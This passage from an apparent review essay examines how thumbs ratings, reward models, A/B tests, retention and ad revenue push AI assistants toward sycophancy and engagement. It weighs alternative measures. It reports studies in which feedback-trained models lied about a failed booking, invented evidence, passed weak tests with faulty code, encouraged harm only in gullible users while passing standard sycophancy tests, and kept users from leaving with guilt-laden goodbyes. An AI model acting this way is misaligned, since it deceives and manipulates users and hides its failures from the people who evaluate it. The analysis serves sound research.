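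Who does the rating may also matter. Shapira and colleagues suspect that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who asked the question also judges the answers, because people with a false belief will tend to prefer answers that agree with it. They have not tested this. If they are right, a user's thumbs-up is more likely to encourage sycophancy than an independent rater's choice, because users rate answers to their own questions.

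Companies increasingly replace human raters with AI judges that follow written criteria, but these judges can also favour sycophantic answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched thousands of values and picked 20 that were likely to make a judge do this, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. A small model trained with criteria that emphasized these values agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained with criteria that played them down. The effect is modest, and the values were chosen to produce it. Some values picked at random increased inappropriate agreement, while others reduced it.

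*Who's in Charge?* contains the test closest to current practice at a large company. Sharma and colleagues wanted to see whether training would reinforce the disempowering answers that Claude.ai users had rated favourably. They generated 360 prompts designed to provoke such answers and collected 32 responses to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then picked the responses that scored highest with a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

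Picking more selectively with this reward model changed the share of disempowering answers little. The model therefore neither reproduced nor counteracted the preference seen in users' thumbs ratings. The result is rough, because the AI grader sometimes classified nearly identical answers differently, and the prompts were not typical of real use.

### Training that raises approval

Some experiments went beyond measuring what reward models favour and trained assistants on approval to see how their answers changed. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs. They used three reward signals, one of them a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. People with relevant experience then judged whether the outputs were correct, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each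 program.

| | Questions, reward from Arena votes | Questions, reward from ratings of similar answers | Programs, reward for passing two simple tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong outputs accepted before training | 46.7% | 41.0% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs accepted after training | 70.2% | 65.1% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The trained models defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing made-up evidence. They also wrote faulty programs that were harder to read and that passed the few tests people ran.

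This would be the best experimental evidence that ordinary training on ratings widens the gap between approval and accuracy, but its validity is in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and argue that major bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit, which may largely explain a significant portion of the findings. When they corrected the bugs for one experiment, the evidence for the original claims disappeared. They do not dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. The results in the table may still be evidence that people can be fooled by outputs optimized for a poor reward, but not of what a properly working RLHF pipeline does.

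Carroll had co-led an experiment that found this incentive affecting a model's behavior, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The team repeatedly trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. When a flight booking failed and the user could not see the error, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, because users disliked hearing about errors. It also learned to encourage drug use or violence when simulated users wanted that encouragement.

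The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the therapy-style conversations easy to win over in this way. These users' background descriptions contained hints that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. After training, the model encouraged harmful behaviour in these users and treated the other 98% appropriately. This fits the mathematics of RLHF, which changes the odds of an answer separately for each prompt. If a prompt contains clues about the user, training can make the assistant more agreeable with one kind of person without changing how it behaves with everyone else.

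Such targeting would be hard to find, because when 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking scenario the trained model then subtly tried to talk the user out of the trip instead of lying. Mixing in safety training improved test scores more than it improved behaviour.

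Williams and colleagues used simulated users and chose situations where they expected trouble. They argue that the simulated feedback is plausible for a small minority of users, and that a small minority is enough for a model to learn this kind of targeting. They also cite the experiment by Wen and colleagues as evidence from real people, but that support is weaker now that Carroll and others have challenged the experiment. Nobody has yet shown this kind of targeting with real users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

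Training can also produce sycophancy when raters reward only a pleasant manner. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained models to be warmer using answers rewritten to add empathy, reassurance and the tone of a trusted friend. The rewriting instructions were to keep every factual detail unchanged. Bhattacharjee and colleagues summarize the result as showing that such training can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy.

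If warmth itself makes an assistant more likely to agree, a company could reward only warmth and still get an assistant that agrees too much. The instructions also told the rewriter to validate users' feelings, and a model may easily go on to validate their claims as well. Isley and colleagues largely avoided this effect by having a model form its judgment first and then soften the wording.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

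OpenAI published two accounts of its withdrawn update, making it the best-documented case of ratings causing problems in a real product. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Willison (2025) called this account "relatively thin" but later welcomed the second, comparing it to a good report on a technical outage.

According to the second account, OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift.

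Changing only the weights of the signals can do this, as an invented example shows. Suppose a sycophantic answer scores 0.3 below a frank one on the main signal and 0.4 above it on the thumbs signal. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and the thumbs signal 0.2, the sycophantic answer is 0.16 behind overall (−0.24 + 0.08). If the weights are equal, it is 0.05 ahead (−0.15 + 0.20). With a penalty weight of 0.1, an assistant that initially gave each answer half the time would give the sycophantic one 17% of the time in the first case and 62% in the second.

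Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally had good results, but none of the tests that could block a release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers who had talked to it said its behaviour felt "slightly off", though their concerns were more about tone and style than sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' positive signals than to the testers' impressions, and released the update on 24 and 25 April.

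The A/B test was poor evidence for the release because it relied partly on thumbs ratings, which the update had just trained the model to improve. A good result was therefore expected whether or not the answers had become more useful. The expert testers were the only people in the process whose judgment didn't depend on whether an answer had pleased them as users.

After the release, OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days. By Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was behaving badly, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI says the model had not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

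OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a model's release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some models early. In its first account, it said it would revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", which would mean training on delayed signals. Some later OpenAI models have done well on sycophancy tests, including GPT-5.6 Terra in Isley and colleagues' quarrel test, but these results don't show which changes worked, or whether any did.

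The case is limited evidence about thumbs ratings because OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, and neither account separates the effect of the thumbs signal from that of the other changes. Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it sometimes worsen sycophancy, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. The case is much better evidence about release decisions, because OpenAI acknowledges that it wrongly trusted a favourable A/B test over its testers' doubts.

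### Public leaderboards

Ratings also influence companies that never train on them. Chatbot Arena publicly ranks models by its visitors' votes, and Wen and colleagues point out that companies use such rankings to evaluate, train and advertise their products. They add that the voters are often anonymous and untrained, and may spend about a minute on each judgment.

Chatbot Arena's scores use the same mathematics as a reward model. On the Elo scale, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote. A bonus of 0.3 for agreement would add about 52 points if it applied in every vote. If it applied in only one vote in ten, because most questions leave nothing to agree with, it would add about 5. Even 5 points could change the order of two closely ranked models.

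In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' data, Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreeable answers more when more was at stake for the user. The preferred answer was more often the more agreeable of the two than the less agreeable, by 8 percentage points for low-stakes questions and 16 for high-stakes ones. In HH-RLHF, this gap shrank from 12.5 points for low-stakes questions to 3 for high-stakes ones. But the two answers in an Arena vote usually come from different models, so some voters may have picked the answer from the better model, which happened to be the more agreeable one.

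The evidence that style wins votes is less direct. Wen and colleagues cite an experiment by Singhal and colleagues, in which a model trained on votes from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, learned to write longer and worse answers. Hosking and colleagues' raters missed more errors in assertive texts, and Isley and colleagues' participants preferred the same verdict when it was worded more kindly. None of these studies used Chatbot Arena, but its voters face a similar task, often with less time and no way to check the answer. They can judge style most easily, and a company that wants to climb the ranking can improve a model's style faster than its accuracy.

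## Does repeat use show that an assistant is good for its users?

A company that distrusts thumbs-up ratings and votes can instead track whether people come back. People drop tools that fail them, so retention could reveal value that a single rating misses. The company has a record of every visit, even from the many users who never rate anything, and coming back takes time and sometimes money. Users also decide whether to return after they have had time to discover problems. A programmer who gave a script a thumbs-up on Monday and found on Wednesday that it had deleted her files probably won't change her rating, but she may well stop using the assistant.

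Some evidence suggests that it does. In Conlon and Schwardmann's thirty tasks, extra sycophancy made people slightly less keen to use the same chatbot again, so a company that tracked return visits would have had no reason to add it. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) note in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* that companion apps, which offer users an artificial friend or partner, have sessions as long as those on gaming platforms but lose many users in the long run. Low retention can therefore reveal dissatisfaction even when sessions are long.

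The argument that repeat use shows an assistant is good for its users assumes that people notice when a product is bad for them and use it only as much as they want to, but either assumption can be false.

### An impulsive side and a reflective side

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, start with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes somebody will take it away. The three argue that online platforms make the host's mistake when they treat what users do as evidence of what users want.

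In their mathematical model, a user sees one item after another, such as posts or videos. Four quantities determine how long she stays and what she gets out of it:

- v is the average value of an item to her reflective side, as long as that side is still interested.
- W is the value of what she could otherwise do in the same time.
- q is the chance, after each item, that her reflective side still wants more.
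- p is the chance that an item appeals to her impulsive side, which then goes on to the next item before her reflective side can object. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

While the reflective side is interested, which lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, the user gains v − W per item. Once it has had enough, she keeps going only as long as each item appeals to her impulsive side, which lasts for another p/(1 − p) items on average. She gets nothing from these and loses W on each. This gives two formulas:

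items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective side also decides whether to visit at all, and the user stays away if the net benefit would be negative.

Suppose W is 1, v is 1.5 and q is 0.9, so that the user wants about ten items and gains 0.5 from each. The company then makes its content harder to put down without making it any better:

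| Chance that an item appeals to the impulsive side (p) | Items per visit | Net benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

Use rises by 40% while the benefit falls by 80%, and then the user suddenly quits. The company would see steady success until then. If it had instead made its content interesting for longer, raising q to about 0.93 with p at 0, she would also have looked at 14 items, but with a net benefit of 7. An A/B test that measured only visit length would give the same result for both changes.

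Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants to make its users happy but can see only their behaviour. A company that cared only about profit might do worse, but good intentions alone would not solve the problem.

Content that is hard to put down may also be more enjoyable on reflection, so it isn't always bad. Suppose v rises with p, from 1.5 to as much as 2.5, and the other numbers stay the same. The user is then best off when p is about 0.68 and she looks at about 12 items. A company that maximized use would choose a p of about 0.93, and she would look at about 24 items and gain nothing overall.

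In this model, retention is a better measure than time spent because the reflective side chooses whether to come back. A return visit shows that the user expects some net benefit, but not how much, since she returns just as reliably for a benefit of 1 as for a benefit of 5. In a real population, the people with the best alternatives would leave first, and those with little else to do would remain. At a p of 0.8, for example, someone whose alternative is worth 1.1 instead of 1 would already stay away.

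### Whether the model fits assistants

The model applies to an assistant only if people sometimes continue conversations they would rather end. This is less obvious for an assistant than for a video feed that plays the next item automatically, because the user usually has to type something to continue. Somebody who wants a formula fixed has little reason to continue once it works. Conversations for company or reassurance have no natural end like this, so the model fits them better.

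Repeat use shows that an assistant is good for its users only if they also judge correctly how much they benefit from it. A user can tell when a chatbot bores her, but she probably can't judge advice whose consequences she never sees. Suppose that 1,000 people ask about a quarrel, and a more validating version of an assistant gives 100 of them advice that damages a relationship. Twenty of these find out and leave. If the pleasant answers also bring back 30 people who would otherwise have drifted away, retention rises by ten people. The users in this example are mistaken about what the advice did rather than acting on impulse, and the model leaves out such mistakes.

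Kleinberg and colleagues also hold the value of the alternative constant, but an assistant might lower it. If the user in the table at p = 0.8 loses touch with friends and her alternative falls from 1 to 0.8, her net benefit per visit rises from 1 to 3.8. She now has more reason to return, although the assistant is no better and her life without it is worse. The slightly lower satisfaction with social life in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial gives some support to this possibility. The model also leaves out how an addictive substance changes the way a person feels without it.

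### When users say goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether a chatbot's wording can keep people in a conversation they have decided to end. They had noticed that users of companion apps often say goodbye before leaving, which signals to the app that they want to go. Across three sets of conversations, 11.5% to 23.2% included a goodbye, and long conversations were more likely to include one.

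The researchers first had GPT-4o play a user on six popular companion apps. GPT-4o said goodbye after four exchanges, and two of the researchers classified the app's reply. Of 1,000 replies from five of the apps, 37.4% contained emotional tactics to keep the user from leaving, such as guilt or a hint of something interesting to come. The share ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness app called Flourish, gave no such replies in 200 attempts.

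The audit doesn't show that the companies planned these replies. Users create many of the characters on such apps, and a language model playing a devoted companion may become clingy without being instructed to. But the contrast with Flourish suggests that companies can avoid such replies if they want to.

The team then ran an experiment with 1,161 people, who chatted with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then had to send a farewell message. Jessie replied with either a plain goodbye or one of five manipulative messages, and participants could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange on a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table shows results from both experiments.

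| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to tell the user | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving so early | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

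All five manipulative replies made people stay longer. Of the participants who kept talking, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave, and many stayed out of politeness. In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, hinting that the chatbot had more to tell them again made people stay, but they expected no more fun from continuing than people who got a plain goodbye. This was true after both five and fifteen minutes of conversation.

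A company that tracks retention might avoid some of these tactics, but not the most effective one. Replies in which the assistant pleaded with users or pretended to grab them made people much more likely to want to quit, so a company that used them could lose customers. Hinting at one more thing kept people longest and did not increase their intention to quit, although they rated it as more manipulative than a plain goodbye.

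The longest delay in the experiments averaged just over a minute and a half, and participants were paid to chat with a stranger's chatbot, which may have made them more patient than ordinary users. Nobody measured whether they came back the next day or whether the extra conversation did them any good. Participants rated how much fun they expected from continuing, not how much they had. Intending to quit an invented app is also easier than giving up a companion after a year. The results are good evidence that a chatbot's wording can increase use without making the conversation more appealing, but weak evidence about long-term retention.

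### What OpenAI counts

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI rejects time spent as a goal. It says it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The company does pay attention to whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, because it sees this as a sign of usefulness. It also says that people whom ChatGPT genuinely helps will want to subscribe "for the long haul".

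The view that repeat use shows an assistant is good for its users has some support in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, where users think more carefully about whether to return than about whether to continue. But this view depends on users knowing whether they were helped. OpenAI announced reminders to take a break during long sessions, and its example had two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Counting clicks on the second button as approval would include people who only wanted to stop.

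*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the company. According to four employees, people who tried the GPT-4o update that OpenAI soon withdrew for sycophancy were more likely to return daily. In this case retention favoured the same version as the other signals in the trial, so it did not correct their errors. A longer trial might have given a different result, since many users complained about the flattery as soon as everyone had the update.

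The newspaper also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These reports can't show how often ChatGPT caused such crises, but some of the people came back every day for many hours, and a company that measured success by retention would have counted them as successes. In a later analysis, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 1.2 million people.

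GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was less validating than GPT-4o, and outside experts judged it safer. Some users found it cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange", telling employees that the company faced unprecedented competition and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. One goal in an accompanying memo was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

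The people who complained were not necessarily asking for flattery. Isley and colleagues showed that an assistant can be warm without giving way on the facts. A colder assistant may also have served some people worse. But a daily user count does not separate people who return for warmth from those who return for flattery, and a target based on it favours frequent visits over useful ones. Someone who gets all the help she needs in one visit a week is counted once that week, while someone who asks for reassurance every day is counted seven times.

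### What each way of earning money rewards

A subscription brings in the same amount whether the customer sends ten messages a month or a thousand. Since each answer uses computing power that the company pays for, the company has little reason to prolong conversations, and its most profitable customers pay every month but rarely use the product. It needs customers to think the service is worth renewing. Good answers encourage them to renew when they can judge those answers, but so do habit, attachment and unfounded confidence. OpenAI's April 2025 update could have done well on renewals too, because people who are more likely to come back daily may also be more likely to pay.

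Usage pricing charges for each message or for the amount of text, so providers earn more from the continued use that Anderson and colleagues warn about. An assistant that needs four attempts to fix a program could earn more than one that needs two. However, customers can see the cost of each extra round, which gives them a reason to limit their use. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, a price per message makes each further step more costly to the user's reflective side, though the impulsive side may ignore the price until the bill arrives. Visible prices best protect businesses that watch their budgets.

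Ads earn a company nothing from a user who gets her answer and leaves before seeing one. The company gains when more people come more often, and when their conversations get closer to a purchase. It doesn't always gain from longer conversations, since payment may depend on clicks or sales. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (31 August 2026) reports that most of the company's ad campaigns now use bids per click or bids that aim for a result such as a sale.

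In December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, delayed work on advertising to concentrate on improving ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Less than seven weeks later, OpenAI announced ad tests and the worldwide launch of Go, an $8-a-month subscription, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). Ads appear only on the free and Go plans, not on Plus, Pro or Enterprise, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe*.

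By the end of August 2026, OpenAI's ads were running in more than 40 countries and earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year. The company wants $100 billion a year by 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). It has more than a billion weekly users, so the August rate is less than a dollar per user per year. OpenAI could close the gap by finding more users or charging advertisers more. It could also show more ads in each conversation or get people to have more conversations, both of which would change the product.

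To prevent this, OpenAI has published principles under which ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, advertisers can't see private conversations, and the company does not optimize for time spent. The blogger Reece (2026) doubts that these principles will last, because a company that makes money from ads will find it hard not to optimize for more of them. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that the ads had had no impact on its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them. These results are reassuring about whether people mind the ads, but they are little evidence of whether the pursuit of ad revenue will gradually change how the assistant behaves. Such a change would take longer to appear, and users might not notice it.

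Anthropic has decided against advertising, a position its *Claude is a space to think* still stated in October 2026. The company argues there that even ads kept separate from the answers would give it a reason to optimize for time spent and return visits. In its example of a user who has trouble sleeping, an assistant without ads would look into stress, habits and the bedroom, while one with ads would also have to consider whether there was something to sell. The company adds that the most useful conversation may be a short one.

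Anthropic benefits from drawing this contrast with a competitor, and its income from subscriptions and business contracts also depends on repeat customers. Its choice has drawbacks too. OpenAI points out that ads help pay for free access, and somebody who can't afford a subscription may be better off with a good answer next to a labelled ad than with a worse answer or none. Anthropic acknowledges the drawbacks and that other companies might reasonably decide differently.

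Companion apps held users back whether or not they showed ads. When De Freitas and colleagues tested five of them, PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai showed ads, while Replika and Character.ai relied on subscriptions and other purchases. The three with ads held users back in 43% of their replies on average, compared with 29% for the other two. But Chai did so least often of the five, despite having ads, and Replika did so in 31% of its replies without them. Five apps are too few to separate the effect of ads from other differences between the apps.

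### Regulators and lawsuits

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025 (*Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, 2025). An inquiry collects information and does not by itself forbid a design. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in November 2025 that OpenAI faced five lawsuits over deaths, and De Freitas and colleagues mention legal disputes involving Character.ai and Chai.

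Public anger may be a poor guide for regulators who want to limit designs that prolong use. De Freitas and colleagues also asked readers of the invented exchange whether the company should be liable for its chatbot's reply. On a 100-point scale, the average score was 76 when the chatbot grabbed the user's arm, 64 when it hinted at one more thing, and 58 when it simply said goodbye. The difference between the last two was not significant. An authority that acted mainly on complaints would therefore hear more about the crudest replies than about the hint, which kept people longest.

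## What could be measured instead of immediate approval?

A company can't learn from a thumbs-up or a return visit whether the woman made up with her sister. It would have to ask her later. To learn whether the assistant's advice was sound, it would have to examine the conversation more carefully than she did when she rated it. Researchers have tried several ways of doing this in experiments, but companies have published little about using them in their products.

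### Asking again later

The smallest change is to ask users to rate an answer later, once they know its consequences. This is called a hindsight rating. The woman who gave the validating answer six points might give it two after a month without hearing from her sister. The company could also ask whether she regrets what she did.

Asking a user a month later how things turned out is easy, but the company has to keep a record of what she asked about until then. If she asked about a quarrel with her sister, a notification asking how it went could appear on a screen that someone else is looking at. Many people will ignore the question. Simulating the consequences and showing them to the rater avoids the wait, but the rating is then only as good as the simulation.

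An assistant could also keep regret low without giving good advice. If it always recommended waiting, users would have fewer mistakes to look back on. If it kept assuring the woman that she had done all she could, she might regret nothing and still not be speaking to her sister.

Akbulut and colleagues asked participants in their five-day trial whether they regretted what they had shared or decided. People whose assistant had information about them, from a survey or from memory, did not report significantly more regret than the control group (d = 0.13 and 0.08). With 992 people spread over several groups, the trial could easily have missed effects this small, and few decisions go visibly wrong within days.

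Follow-up questions can also cover events, such as whether the sister replied or the landlord fixed the heating. The answers depend less on the user's mood than a rating does, and they can show that the user never followed the advice. Nearly all of Luettgau and colleagues' participants answered such questions, but ordinary users may be less likely to, since they haven't signed up for a study.

For some problems, a device can record the outcome. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) describes a chatbot that coached people to be more active, with weekly surveys and a final interview. Participants said it helped them stick to their plans, but they found the first session the most helpful and the later ones short and repetitive. A rating after the first session would have missed this decline. The paper suggests giving the chatbot access to past activity data so that it could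 mention yesterday's step count. The same data would let the company measure users' activity without surveys, but the company would then have a running record of how much they move.

Immediate approval and later outcomes sometimes agree. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), 94 people who had talked to a chatbot about a breakup rated their willingness to recommend it at 7.92 out of 10, compared with 5.80 among 109 people who had only filled in a survey in an app. Immediately afterwards, 61.7% of the chatbot group and 19.3% of the survey group reported a sudden insight. Among those who answered a week later, the shares were 55.7% and 22.8%, and the paper also reports a lasting reduction in distress. But the chatbot beat the survey on every measure, and two chatbots would be harder to tell apart, so the result doesn't show that ratings would pick the better one.

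Outcomes also have many causes, and whether the sister forgives the woman depends largely on the sister. Randomly assigning users to two versions solves part of this problem, because unforgiving sisters will be about equally common in both groups. The company can then tell which version led to better outcomes, but not which of that version's habits was responsible. The company could still make its results look better than they are, for example by counting a problem as solved when the user stops asking about it.

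### Three measures and three winners

Suppose a company randomly assigns 10,000 people to its current advice assistant and 10,000 to each of two new versions. The first new version takes the user's side more often. The second asks what the other person might say and suggests talking to them. One in five users of each assistant answers a survey 30 days later. The figures are invented.

| Assistant | Thumbs-up, among those who rated | Regret after 30 days, among those who answered | Came back within 30 days |
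|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 80% | 12% | **44%** |
| Validating version | **84%** | 14% | 41% |
| Questioning version | 76% | **9%** | 38% |

The company would release the validating version if it went by thumbs-up ratings, and the questioning version if it went by regret. If it went by return visits, it would keep its current assistant.

Each result has a plausible cause. People enjoy support, so the validating version gets the best ratings, but some of its users fall out with somebody, realize why and leave. The current assistant gives vague advice, so people come back to discuss the same quarrel. The questioning version often settles the matter in one conversation, so its users have less to regret and less reason to return.

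Regret seems the best of the three measures, and with 2,000 answers per assistant, chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 12% and 9%. But the figures depend on who answers. If people who regret following the questioning version's advice are annoyed with it and answer the survey half as often as its other users, while users of the other two assistants answer equally often with or without regrets, then the true regret rate for the questioning version would be about 16.5%, the highest of the three. The company could check by paying a few hundred randomly chosen non-responders to answer, but it would still learn nothing about the people its users had quarrelled with.

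### What people want on reflection

Reflective endorsement is what people approve of when they are calm and informed. A week after the quarrel, the company could show the woman both answers, along with her sister's reasons for staying away, and ask which answer she would want next time. Her choice would depend less on how much the validating answer comforted her that evening. But the company doesn't know the sister's reasons, and to learn them it would have to question someone who never agreed to take part.

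A less expensive option is to ask people in advance how they want an assistant to treat them when they are upset, then compare its behaviour with their answers. But people may ask for qualities they don't like in practice. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. Yet participants in their own study liked the accuracy-first persona least, though perhaps only because of its manner. A company could also word its survey to get the answer it wanted, since hardly anybody objects to an assistant that is "honest and supportive".

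### Performance without the assistant

Researchers find out whether people have learned from an assistant by testing them without it afterward. Bastani and colleagues did this with mathematics students, and Shen and Tamkin with programmers. Users' ratings can't replace such a test, because people rate the help they got, not what they can now do alone.

Tests of what users have learned take up participants' time and need a comparison group that learned without AI. A test after a month would show more about lasting skill than one right after the task, but by then some people would have dropped out or learned the material elsewhere. At work, an employer might want to see the scores. A tutoring company could improve its results by drilling students on the test questions. These tests also apply only to skills that the user wants to keep.

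Researchers can also check whether people follow an assistant when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Suppose an assistant gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. With one version, people accept 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. With a version that flags uncertain answers, they accept 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. If people who reject an answer find the correct one on their own half the time, they end up with 80 correct answers using the first version and 83 using the second. But they accept 92 answers from the first and only 78 from the second, so a company that measured trust by how often people accept answers would choose the worse version.

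Kim and colleagues' medical questions and Zhou and colleagues' trivia game both allowed this kind of measurement because the researchers knew the correct answers. Nobody has a set of correct answers for a family quarrel. In a real product, the company would have to wait until the truth emerged or deceive its customers by planting wrong answers.

Researchers can easily ask people whether they check what they read. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of an extension that alerts chatbot users to risks, asked participants in a follow-up survey whether they now verified answers more, less or about as much as before. It also asked what they had in mind when they rated their trust in chatbots: the chatbot itself, their experience of using it with the extension, or both. This second question shows how hard a trust score is to interpret, even for the researchers who wrote the scale.

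### Well-being and relationship questionnaires

Anderson and colleagues recommend two established questionnaires for studies of assistants. The Satisfaction with Life Scale measures how far people agree with five statements about their life as a whole. The PERMA Profiler covers positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Anderson and colleagues suggest using both alongside outcomes specific to the decision or behaviour in question.

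Questionnaires like these can pick up effects that nobody would connect with a particular answer, such as the lower satisfaction with other people that Ibrahim and colleagues found after three weeks with a sycophantic assistant. But conversations with an assistant are a small part of most people's lives, so the effects are small. When Zhao and colleagues had people give up AI for two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations. A company would need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. If only 5% of users answered, the company would have to send the questionnaire to more than 31,000 people per group.

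Answers about mood and loneliness are also sensitive, and it is awkward for a company that sells companionship to hold them. The easiest way for a company to cheat is to use many scales. If it tried ten unrelated ones, each with a 5% chance of a positive result by luck, it would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.95^10), which it could then advertise. Naming the main scale before the study prevents this.

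### Reading the conversations

Experts can judge an answer before it affects anyone. In a blind review, they don't know whether a person or a model wrote the answer, or which version of the model. Physicians' ratings of GPT-3's medical answers showed that blinding matters. Experts can also catch problems that users miss, as OpenAI's testers partly did before the April 2025 update.

Experts would need more than 330 hours to review 2,000 conversations at ten minutes each. The conversations would also have to be invented or come from users who agreed to let strangers read them. A company can find qualified reviewers for medical or legal answers, but no reviewer is an expert on these two sisters. Reviewers know only what the woman told the assistant, so they can say that it should have asked why her sister stayed away, but they can't say why she did. A company that picks the reviewers can pick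 lenient ones.

Language models can grade far more conversations than experts can. The best-documented example is Sharma and colleagues' audit of Claude.ai for disempowerment potential. The software also grouped and summarized the conversations, so researchers could see patterns without reading individual chats. The grading instructions describe each level of severity. For value judgments, a mild case is a user who occasionally asks what the assistant thinks is right, and a severe case is a user who systematically leaves moral judgments to it.

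The audit also graded four warning signs: treating the assistant as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability such as a personal crisis. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. Potential harm was generally more common in conversations with stronger warning signs, so a company could use the signs to decide which conversations to review more closely.

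An audit includes people who never rate anything, and it can show which of the assistant's habits cause trouble. Where Claude might have distorted a user's beliefs, it most often did so through sycophantic validation, followed by giving precise answers to questions that nobody could answer precisely. The most common subject was what other people think or feel, which is what the woman wanted to know about her sister.

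Most of the consequences come after the transcript ends, so the researchers think their counts of actual harm are probably too low. Their definition also leaves out most loss of skill. For example, they don't consider people disempowered if they have forgotten how to navigate by the stars but have GPS. An audit using this definition would flag few conversations in which programmers finish their work but learn nothing. Although no employee reads the chats, a model still searches people's most private conversations for signs of distress.

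### Users kept on the old version

An A/B test usually ends when the company picks a winner, but the company could keep a small random group of users on the old version for six months or a year, a common practice with online products. Comparing them with everyone else can reveal effects that build up slowly, such as dependence, and effects that fade as the novelty wears off.

Running two versions costs money, and the people kept on the older version may miss a real improvement. They may also use a competitor's product or a second account, which makes the groups more alike. The nearest published evidence for assistants is Zhao and colleagues' experiment, but it lasted only weeks and compared using AI with not using it.

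A long-term comparison is useful only if it tracks the right outcome. According to Denton and colleagues, the designers of recommender systems, which choose what people see on online platforms, learned that clicks and likes were poor guides to users' interests and started optimizing for long-term value. But they mostly measured this value by retention and sustained engagement, and optimizing for these can worsen problems such as addiction. A company would repeat this mistake if it withheld a change from some users for a year and then compared only how often each group returned.

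### ELEPHANT

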